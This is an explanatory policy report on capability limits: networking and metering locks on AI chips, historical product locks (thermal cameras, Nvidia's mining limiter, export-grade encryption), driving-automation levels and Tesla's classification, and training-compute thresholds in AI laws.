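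The agency's example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips. The chips could exchange data with each other at full speed, but the set could communicate with outside devices at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each chip would prove to the others that it belonged to the set with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in a tamperproof part of the chip. A buyer could train small and medium models but could not join many sets into a large cluster.

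A set of chips would need about 22 minutes to pass on one full round of updates for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, while training usually requires an exchange every few seconds. This assumes two bytes for each of the model's 671 billion weights. But developers can rearrange training so that groups of chips work alone for longer between exchanges. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2023 that a method called DiLoCo cut communication about 500-fold without harming the results, though on fairly small models. Such methods would weaken a limit on connections by making training less dependent on them.

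A set of 256 chips as fast as DeepSeek's would have needed about 15 months for the V3 run. That delay would be a serious obstacle for a company racing its rivals but a mild one for a patient government. Newer chips are faster, so the agency would have to reduce the number allowed with each generation to keep the ceiling from rising.

Another approach is metering. In 2024 RAND researchers proposed a form called offline licensing, alongside a fixed-set design like the agency's. The chip counts the work it does against an allowance, and when the allowance runs out, it stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence signed by the maker or a regulator. Metering deals with the patient buyer, because the regulator can refuse to renew the licence. The regulator could in principle also use it to distinguish a few chips running for years from thousands running for weeks.

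Both designs have to withstand an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. People have broken many firmware locks on consumer products, and here the attacker might be a state with its own chip laboratories. Someone who extracted the secret key from one chip in a fixed set might be able to make outside equipment pass as a member. With metering, someone who stole the signing key could issue licences for every metered chip. Designers can limit the damage by giving each chip its own key and recording which chips belong together, but this makes repairs harder because data centres regularly replace failed chips.

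Buyers may also refuse the product. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in the H20, including possible tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and argued that adding one would help hackers. A metered chip that stops working when a foreign government withholds a licence would raise the same concern, so it might sell badly in China. The US export control agency seems to have been aware of this problem, as it asked about likely demand along with cost and timing. Its January 2026 rule for the H200 relied on testing and customer checks, with no built-in limit on how many chips a buyer could connect.

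Even a perfect limit on networking would not restrict running models. A connection of 1 GB/s is far too slow for training but can carry hundreds of millions of words a second, more than any service needs. A company with one of these sealed sets could download the strongest open-weight model and run it for as many users as the chips could handle.

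## Locks in thermal cameras, graphics cards and encryption software

A limit built into an AI chip would have to withstand an owner who may have years to try to remove it. Makers of thermal cameras, graphics cards and encryption software have already sold products with some of their capability locked. One of these locks failed within weeks, and another was still in use about fifteen years after the rule behind it ended.

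### Thermal cameras at nine frames a second

A thermal camera makes a picture from the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. The cheaper kind, called uncooled, has a grid of tiny detectors, one for each pixel, that heat up slightly under this radiation. More pixels give more detail, and a higher frame rate, measured in pictures per second or hertz (Hz), records movement better. Electricians use these cameras to find overheating wires, and armies use them to see at night. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who coordinate export controls on fast computers, therefore control thermal cameras too.

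Export controls exempt uncooled thermal cameras with a maximum frame rate of 9 Hz. Such a camera takes a picture every 0.11 seconds, and in that time a walking person moves about 16 cm, a car at 90 km/h moves 2.8 metres and a jet at 250 metres per second moves 28 metres. At 30 Hz, the car moves 0.8 metres between pictures and the jet moves 8 metres. A 9 Hz camera is therefore good for inspecting a fuse box but poor for aiming at something fast. It is also nearly as good as a 30 Hz camera for spotting a person walking towards a fence at night, which armies need to do.

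Makers responded by selling the same model in two speeds. An export sheet from FLIR, a large American maker, lists the 30 Hz version of its PathFindIR camera as controlled and the 9 Hz version in a lighter category. A US Department of Energy guide describes single models with both "fast video" and "slow video" versions, the slow ones needing no licence for most countries.

The 9 Hz exemption does not specify how hard the limit must be to remove, unlike some other exemptions on the same list. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, publishes the Wassenaar text as it applies in Canadian law. Under that text, a thermal camera designed for a car is exempt only if it has a mechanism that stops it working when somebody takes it out of the car. Certain light-amplifying detectors are exempt only if their limiter is part of the detector, or if they cannot work without it.

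The US Commerce Department dealt with unlocking separately, as California later did with kits for tuning e-bikes. A rule in the Federal Register (2009) requires a licence to export, to anywhere but Canada, software that raises these cameras above 9 Hz. The department wanted to stop owners of cameras already abroad from upgrading them. The same rule relaxed the treatment of some faster cameras, so complete cameras fell into three groups:

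| Uncooled camera | Export from the United States after May 2009 |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 9 Hz | No licence for most countries, but one for certain military uses in China |
| Above 9 and up to 60 Hz, with at most 111,000 pixels | No licence for Canada and 36 other countries if the buyer is civilian; elsewhere officials usually approve |
| Above 60 Hz, or more than 111,000 pixels | Licence generally needed for everywhere but Canada |

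Foreign armies found the slow cameras useful even without unlocking them. In February 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2016) reported that a review by several US agencies had found 9 Hz cameras built into foreign military equipment, and proposed to control such sales. One company replied that it knew of no such case and that the cameras were often cheap consumer goods sold in shops. In the final rule that October, the Bureau answered that the government knew of 9 Hz cameras "being used and advertised in foreign military commodities". From 31 December 2016, exporters needed a licence for a 9 Hz camera if they knew the buyer was military or would build it into military equipment. The agency kept the speed limit for ordinary buyers but went back to judging other sales by the customer.

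Foreign competition then undercut the stricter rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) had already found that countries outside the Wassenaar group were selling uncooled cameras of every size, and concluded that the number of pixels did not indicate military use. In February 2024 the bureau stopped requiring a licence for sales of cameras, including 9 Hz models, to military users in a group of friendly countries. *Export Controls for Cameras Revised*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, attributes the change to factories outside the United States, including in China, that now make such cameras and sell them widely. Exporters still need a licence if the camera will go into foreign-made military equipment, except in Australia, Canada and Britain.

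### A $1,000 camera with a $6,000 sensor

FLIR also locked its cameras for purely commercial reasons. Vision Systems Design's *FLIR Systems releases seven new E-Series thermal imaging cameras* lists the cheapest model, the E4, at 80 by 60 pixels and the top model, the E8, at 320 by 240, sixteen times as many. Both contained the same hardware, but the E4's firmware discarded most of the detail. *Adventures with Infrared*, an owner's account, puts the price of the E4 at about $1,000 and the E8 at about $6,000.

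In autumn 2013, mikeselectricstuff posted a teardown of the FLIR E4 on an electronics forum (*Flir E4 Thermal imaging camera teardown*, 2013). Other hobbyists soon worked out how the firmware set the resolution, and by early November they could give an E4 the full resolution of an E8. According to *Adventures with Infrared*, owners also gained functions that FLIR had switched off even on the E8. FLIR rushed out new firmware, but an owner later reported restoring the resolution of a camera calibrated in 2015.

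The unlock may even have made money for FLIR. In a poll on the forum about whether the unlock had led members to buy an E4, 805 members cast 983 votes, with multiple answers allowed.

| Answer | Votes |
| --- | --- |
| Had not considered a thermal camera before, but would buy an E4 at this resolution | 444 |
| Were looking at rival cameras at a similar price, and switched to the E4 | 275 |
| Had planned to buy a dearer model in the series, and would now get the E4 | 49 |
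| Probably would, once people could do it without opening the case | 164 |
| No, but were looking for a different cheap FLIR to unlock | 51 |

Judging by these answers, FLIR gained many more sales than it lost. But the voters were hobbyists, and probably did not include building inspectors who would have paid $6,000. Readers of Hackaday (2013), a website for electronics enthusiasts, argued about the ethics of the unlock. One reasoned that FLIR surely made a profit at $1,000, so the buyer had paid for the hardware in full. That defence works for a price lock, where only the seller can lose. The unlock did not affect the export rules either, because the 9 Hz exemption has no pixel limit and the E8 also runs at 9 Hz.

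### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers were competing with cryptocurrency miners for graphics cards. Mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, meant repeating one calculation, called a hash, as fast as possible for a chance of payment. In February Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, to 25 million hashes a second, without slowing games.

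Nvidia had said that several layers of security protected the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*. Within weeks the company undid the limit with a test driver for software developers. Notebookcheck reported that cards using the driver mined at 45 to 50 million hashes a second. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the file, but people could still download copies. TechPowerUp (2021) pointed out on 15 March that miners could keep this driver and ignore every later one.

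Nvidia released a revised limiter that May and put it on nearly all the cards in the series. It lasted longer than the earlier one, and NiceHash, a mining software company, worked for months to get around it.

| Date | Cards affected | Mining speed, as a share of what the card could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | RTX 3060 with Nvidia's test driver | Up to 100% |
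| May 2021 | Most of the series, with the revised limiter | About 50% |
| August 2021 | The same, with NiceHash's software | 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | The same, except two models with a third version of the limiter | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | Those two models | 90% |

The August and 7 May figures come from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, and the last figure comes from TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* adds that NiceHash's mining app removed the limit automatically. NiceHash did not reveal its method, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond.

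The revised limiter held fully for about three months and partly for a year. That may have been long enough, because mining was already becoming less of a factor. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) notes that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, and Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

### Weak encryption that outlived its rule

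In the 1990s the US government tried to stop exports of strong encryption, so software companies gave foreign customers versions with short keys. RSA, which is widely used to secure web connections, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the traffic. In the export version, the public number was 512 bits long, or about 155 digits. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), officials thought this was strong enough for everyday use but still breakable by the government.

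That gap between the government and everybody else soon closed. In 1999 researchers factored a number of this length in several months with hundreds of computers. The United States dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. By 2015, factoring a number of this length took about seven hours and cost as little as $100.

A browser and a web server open a connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support, and many servers still supported the weak export methods. In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack, in which someone controlling the network between the browser and the server makes the server offer an export key. A bug then caused browsers on Android phones, iPhones and Macs to accept the weak key although they had not requested it.

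Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues at the University of Michigan scanned the internet's web servers daily to see which were open to the attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) reports that they found 36.7 per cent of the 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates vulnerable. These included the sites of the White House, the tax authority and the National Security Agency, which breaks codes for the government. Fewer people were at risk than the figure suggests, because the attack only worked on visitors with faulty browsers.

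The Logjam attack followed two months later. It targeted another method, Diffie-Hellman, in which two computers use a public prime number to agree on a secret key. The export version used 512-bit primes, and 8.4 per cent of the million most popular web domains still supported it. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it in advance. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) reports that 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers needed only about a minute to break any connection that used it, which exposed 7 per cent of the million most popular secure sites.

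The weak encryption mode stayed in software long after the law stopped requiring it, because no one was responsible for removing it and leaving it in caused no visible harm. The limit was meant to help American spies read foreigners' communications, but it eventually left Americans' communications open to anyone with $100 to spend on an attack.

### Why some locks lasted longer

FLIR could have fitted the E4 with a real 80 by 60 sensor, whose resolution no firmware change could have raised. Making one sensor and selling it at several prices was presumably cheaper. Nvidia had less choice, because the circuits that mine cryptocurrency also run games. Its limiter had to detect one use of a general ability without restricting the others, and it relied on the driver, which owners can replace. Nvidia also needed an unlimited driver for its own engineers, so there was always one that could leak.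 AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* concludes that software security is only as strong as its weakest part.

Few people had the skill to break these locks, but in each case only one person or team needed it. A few hobbyists understood the E4's firmware, and thousands of owners could follow their instructions. NiceHash let graphics card owners unlock their cards by installing an app. The results of the week's work on one prime could be used against every server that relied on it.

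Under the Wassenaar countries' encryption rules, a maker can ship a product with strong encryption switched off and escape the control until somebody activates the encryption, provided that activation is secure. The text published by Global Affairs Canada requires the activation mechanism to be tied to a single unit or customer, for example through a licence key based on the serial number or a digitally signed certificate. A stolen key then unlocks at most one customer's products. Signed certificates are safer because the product contains only what it needs to check a signature, whereas a secret method for generating licence keys can be extracted from the code. Neither mechanism prevents somebody from altering the software to skip the check and sharing the altered copy.

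Failed locks were harder to fix once customers had the product. FLIR and Nvidia could issue new firmware and drivers, but owners were free not to install them. After FREAK, by contrast, most of the affected sites depended on a few large delivery networks such as Akamai, which immediately began removing the export methods for all their customers. Similarly, a developer can fix an AI model that it runs itself, but it cannot make people who have downloaded the weights install a fix.

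The reward for unlocking also varied a good deal. A miner with 100 limited cards gained as much each day from NiceHash's software as from buying 100 more. A civilian who wanted a faster thermal camera could usually buy one legally after some paperwork, so had little reason to tamper with a slow one. This may be part of why the 9 Hz lock lasted so long, and a bigger part than its engineering. If the licence for the faster version had been impossible to get, owners would have tried much harder to break the lock.

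## Driver assistance and automated driving

Regulators already classify driving software by its limits, but the classification depends mostly on what the maker intends and very little on how well the software drives. A car maker whose software steers, brakes and accelerates can qualify for lighter rules by telling the driver to keep watching the road, whereas a maker of thermal cameras can qualify for lighter export rules by lowering the camera's frame rate.

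### What the six levels mean

Regulators borrow the line from SAE International, an engineering association whose standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | California automated-driving permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Driver | Not required |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Not required |
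| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Not required |
| 3 | Drives in set conditions and asks the user to take over when it cannot continue | System | Required |
| 4 | Drives in set conditions and stops safely by itself if something fails | System | Required |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | System | Required |

The levels describe features, so one car can have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature.

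SAE International explains in *J3016* (2021) that driving automation levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the maker's design intent, because no set of tests can conclusively establish them. A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean greater driving skill. A Level 4 shuttle on a fixed campus route may be a much weaker driver than a Level 2 system that copes with city traffic.

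Outsiders therefore depend on manufacturers to classify features. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, an industry research report, concludes that classifying a feature correctly requires the manufacturer's description of its proper use. When the US Department of Transportation adopted the levels in 2016, it made manufacturers responsible for determining their own, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed.

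SAE guards against one abuse. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, so a company cannot have it classified as Level 2 just by putting someone in the driver's seat. This works only if the company is honest about its design goal.

### Tesla's letters to California

California requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for cars at Levels 3 to 5. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) excluded driver assistance that cannot keep driving without a person's "constant control or active monitoring". Permit holders must now give the DMV a safety case. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police have also been able to send them notices of alleged traffic violations since July 2026, and they must reply within 72 hours. The maker of a Level 2 car does not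 have these duties, and traffic tickets go to the driver.

In October 2020 Tesla released City Streets, a feature that could stop at traffic lights and turn at junctions, to a small group of employees and customers. It was part of a package sold as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a letter in which Tesla told the DMV that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, among other things. These limits fitted the standard at the time, SAE International's *J3016* (2018), under which the driver has to deal with events that a Level 2 feature misses.

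Tesla also had to show that City Streets was not an early version of something more automated. In a December letter quoted by Electrek, the company said it expected the functionality "to remain largely unchanged" in the full release. At the time, its chief executive, Elon Musk, was predicting Level 5 automation.

DMV officials asked Tesla about the contradiction in a March 2021 call, according to notes released by the California DMV (2021). A Tesla engineer told them that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. He said that to reach a higher level, the software would have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention. The 824 cars in the pilot had driven about 153,000 miles with the feature. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about three million miles without an intervention to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one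 per million miles. The pilot therefore could not have shown that the software was ready, even if no driver had intervened.

The engineer's figure would work as a threshold because anyone with the data could check it. Neither SAE nor California adopted it, so a system can be Level 2 whether its driver must intervene every few miles or every 900,000 miles.

The DMV accepted the classification, along with Tesla's promise to seek permits if it developed Level 3 features, but warned that public misunderstanding and misuse of the technology "can have tragic consequences". In January 2022 it was reconsidering its decision after people posted videos of dangerous driving, as Hawkins reported in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos*.

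Tesla's classification was accurate in 2020, when the software needed supervision. The company relabelled the product by describing it one way to the regulator and another way to customers. Declared purposes also matter in the EU AI Act's exemptions for narrow AI, but they are hard to police when a company's letters conflict with its chief executive's promises.

Tesla's Model Y now falls on both sides of the distinction. In 2025 Tesla started a ride service in San Francisco with safety drivers in the front seats, and Hawkins reported that it called this a robotaxi service without having applied for permits. In Texas, the Model Y carries passengers as a robotaxi with what NHTSA calls an Automated Driving System, its term for Levels 3 to 5. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS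 Certification* (2026). A month later the agency took up a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). When an owner's Model Y speeds in a school zone on FSD, the law treats the speeding as the owner's offence.

California tightened its definition of an autonomous vehicle in April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* covers any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5 and lets the DMV use any relevant information to decide. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that officials added examples of such information for clarity, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media. The DMV could now use a company's tweet about Level 5 as evidence against it. The rules still rely on SAE's levels, though, so a maker can argue that a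 very capable system remains Level 2 because it designed the system for a supervising driver.

### Crash reports, a recall and a name

NHTSA had already stopped relying on the line between Levels 2 and 3 for crash reporting. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report serious crashes involving either automated driving or Level 2 systems. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* explains that a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and, for example, somebody died or went to hospital. The 30-second window prevents a maker from leaving out a crash because the software handed back control a second before impact.

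It also brings in crashes that the software may not have caused. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver told police he had been using driver assistance. Federal accident investigators found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. He now faces a manslaughter charge, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

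In April 2025 NHTSA amended the order, replacing the one-day reporting deadline with a five-day one (Mayer Brown, 2025) but keeping the order's basic structure. Companies were still reporting in autumn 2026. Hill and Parkinson (2026) used partly redacted federal records to identify three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was engaged. Lambert (2026) describes another fatal crash with redacted data, in which Tesla confirmed that Autopilot/FSD was "engaged" when the car crossed a median. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the software or the driver failed. The categories have also caused confusion, and NHTSA says that companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as automated driving and the reverse.

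Federal law also lets NHTSA act on safety defects at any automation level. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because NHTSA had found that the controls on Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In October 2025 it began investigating FSD in 2.88 million Teslas over traffic violations such as running red lights. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025) cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

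Regulators have also targeted the names and marketing of these systems, because a driver who thinks the car drives itself has less reason to watch the road. Automotive Fleet describes early California draft rules that would have banned advertising lower levels of automation as "self-driving". SB 1398, a state law passed in 2022, restricts misleading names for partial automation, and the DMV accused Tesla of deceptive marketing the same year. In December 2025 a judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's state licences to make and sell cars. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla changed its marketing and avoided a halt to sales.

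### A speed limit on the software

United Nations Regulation 157, which many countries apply, set a true capability ceiling for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. When it took effect in January 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice confined them to traffic jams. The limit applied only to the software, so a human could still drive the car faster. An inspector could check the limit by trying to switch the system on at 70 km/h, but could not establish a maker's intentions with a track test.

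Speed is also a good proxy here. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 109 metres from 130 km/h, so its sensors must detect objects much further away at the higher speed. A Level 3 system must also give the user time to take over. The regulation allows ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself, during which it travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

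Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. Delegates from ten other countries and the European Commission were "rather supportive", according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The members approved the change in June 2022, and it applied from January 2023.

Driving Vision News says that the amendment built on experience in various countries since 2020. That experience can have included very little driving by customers, because Mercedes won the first approval under the regulation in December 2021 and began selling its system in Germany in May 2022, a month before the vote. The case for 130 km/h must therefore have rested mainly on engineering and on the new conditions attached to it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) lists requirements on lane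 changes, emergency stops, responses to emergency vehicles and data collection.

Raising the ceiling in exchange for heavier duties is sensible, but crash data from cars limited to 60 km/h would have been a better reason to raise it. Mercedes moved more cautiously than the rule allowed and got German approval for 95 km/h only in December 2024.

### How well people supervise

Makers have a reasonable case for lighter rules at Level 2. Anyone with a licence may drive an ordinary car, and software that the driver can overrule at any moment need not make the worst crash any worse. Requiring permits for every Level 2 system would cover even modest lane-keeping features in millions of family cars. The driver also remains legally responsible, although that does not always protect the maker. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and awarded about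 $243 million against it.

This case depends on drivers watching, and an instruction to supervise cannot make them do so. In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, those whose cars both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. The sample was small, but Google's self-driving project saw similar inattention. It abandoned a system that relied on drivers to take over after cameras caught its testers napping and putting on make-up.

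In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. The agency looked only at crashes, so these figures don't show how often drivers supervise well.

Better software can make a car that relies on driver supervision less safe. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its driver, who has to stay alert, catches 999 out of 1,000. One mistake then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times better, the driver has little to do and may catch only 98 out of 100. One mistake then goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, so the car is half as safe. If the software reached the Tesla engineer's figure of a million miles between mistakes, it would be safer than either version even with the driver asleep. The risk is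 greatest when a system is good enough that drivers stop paying attention but not good enough to drive alone, and Level 2 has no capability ceiling to keep products out of that range.

Carmakers have good reason to build just below Level 3, the level at which the user is allowed to stop watching the road. S&P Global Mobility finds that the industry has adopted "L2+ as a destination in itself" and that many companies are shying away from Level 3. SAE does not recognise L2+ as a category, and an interviewee told its magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that "there is no such thing as Level 2-Plus".

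Tesla says that cars on FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. If so, supervision works well enough in practice, whatever laboratory studies suggest. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis, argues that Tesla's methods understate crashes and that crashes have grown faster than miles driven. It counts 950 crashes in which airbags went off in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Part of the increase could be due to more driving on city streets, which are harder than motorways and rose from 36 to 42 per cent of the miles. Both sides measure the driver and the software together, so neither figure shows how well the software would do alone.

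Carmakers can build in some monitoring of the driver. Older Teslas checked for a hand on the wheel by sensing small turning forces, and people sold weights to fool the sensor. NHTSA ordered one seller to stop in 2018. Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are harder to trick. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated 14 such systems in 2024 on how well they kept drivers engaged and judged 11 poor.

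The maker can also relax these checks with a software update. In *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, Bishop (2023) reports that Musk agreed with a suggestion to drop the hands-on-wheel alerts for anyone with more than 10,000 miles on FSD. If attention fades as people get used to the system, these drivers need the alerts most.

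## Limits on training compute and pretraining loss

Lawmakers chose training compute to single out the most powerful AI models. A developer can work it out before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. Training DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 10 billion chip-seconds, on chips that can do roughly a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, that comes to about 10²⁵ operations. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for each other, so the true figure was probably about a third of that.

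### Where the legal lines are

| Law | Line (operations in training) | Company test | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | A similar revenue test | January 2027 |

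The EU AI Act attaches its duties to individual models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep track of serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses such a risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model that took less compute, so the threshold mostly determines whether the provider or the Commission has the burden of proof.

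In the American laws, by contrast, the 10²⁶ threshold is part of the definition, so developers above it cannot contest their coverage and officials cannot extend the laws to developers below it. California requires any developer of a model above the threshold to publish a report when it releases one. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a company-wide safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among the states.

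The EU can change its compute threshold faster than California, New York or Illinois can. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that the Commission may amend it through delegated acts, which do not need a new law, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York and Illinois also set their thresholds in statute.

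### Claude models below 10²⁶

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, chief architect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in the state laws. Many took far fewer, and the models below the threshold included some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, also gives a prediction from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even without slowing its own research.

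"Most" implies that some Claude models crossed the threshold, so Anthropic presumably still has to keep a safety framework in California. But the state requires release reports model by model, and a frontier model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't need one. The two American conditions must both be met, as in the chip rule of October 2022, which didn't cover a chip that stayed under either of its limits. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10²⁶ operations therefore has no obligations under these laws.

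Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the line to drop to 10²⁵ operations for large developers. This goes against its short-term interest because it would bring more Claude models under the rules, though it would bring in competitors' models as well. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the main objection, from Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. He said the lower line could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed line.

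That last figure does not fit Claude. The worry about startups is more serious. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, so 10²⁵ would cost about $10 million at the same price, which a well-funded startup can afford. But a revenue test would exempt that startup whatever the compute threshold, and the state laws already have one. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against a threshold based on compute alone, like the EU's, than against a lower compute threshold in the American laws.

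### What a fixed number loses each year

Each year, developers can train more capable models without crossing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because they learn to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes exactly 10²⁶ operations to train today, dividing the number of operations needed by six each year. The last column uses the $100 million estimate and assumes that the price of an operation does not fall.

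| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Which lines it still reaches | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ only | $17 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Neither | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | Neither | $0.5 million |

At this rate, efficiency improves tenfold in about 15 months. Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ would therefore restore the coverage it had 15 months earlier, and that coverage would then begin to shrink again. The sixfold figure is an average for general ability, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. But even a threefold yearly gain would offset the tenfold cut in just over two years, and legislatures seldom revise a law that often.

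The number of models above any fixed threshold grows because companies spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of such models in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers had from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total.

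| Models released | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By April 2025 (estimate) | about 30 | 2 |
| By the end of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| By the end of 2028, 90 per cent range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

Not all of these would fall under the EU's rules, since some developers will release models only in other countries and some models are not general-purpose. The forecast for 10²⁶ may also be too high. It relies on outside estimates of training compute, which McCandlish says have often been too large for Claude, and it assumes that developers will divide extra computing power among runs of the same relative sizes as before. If Kaplan is right, a larger share will go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

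In the 1990s, regulators of computers kept raising their limit so that it would not cover office machines. AI regulators also have to raise their limit to keep the list of covered models short, but they have to lower it to keep covering a given ability, so no single limit can do both.

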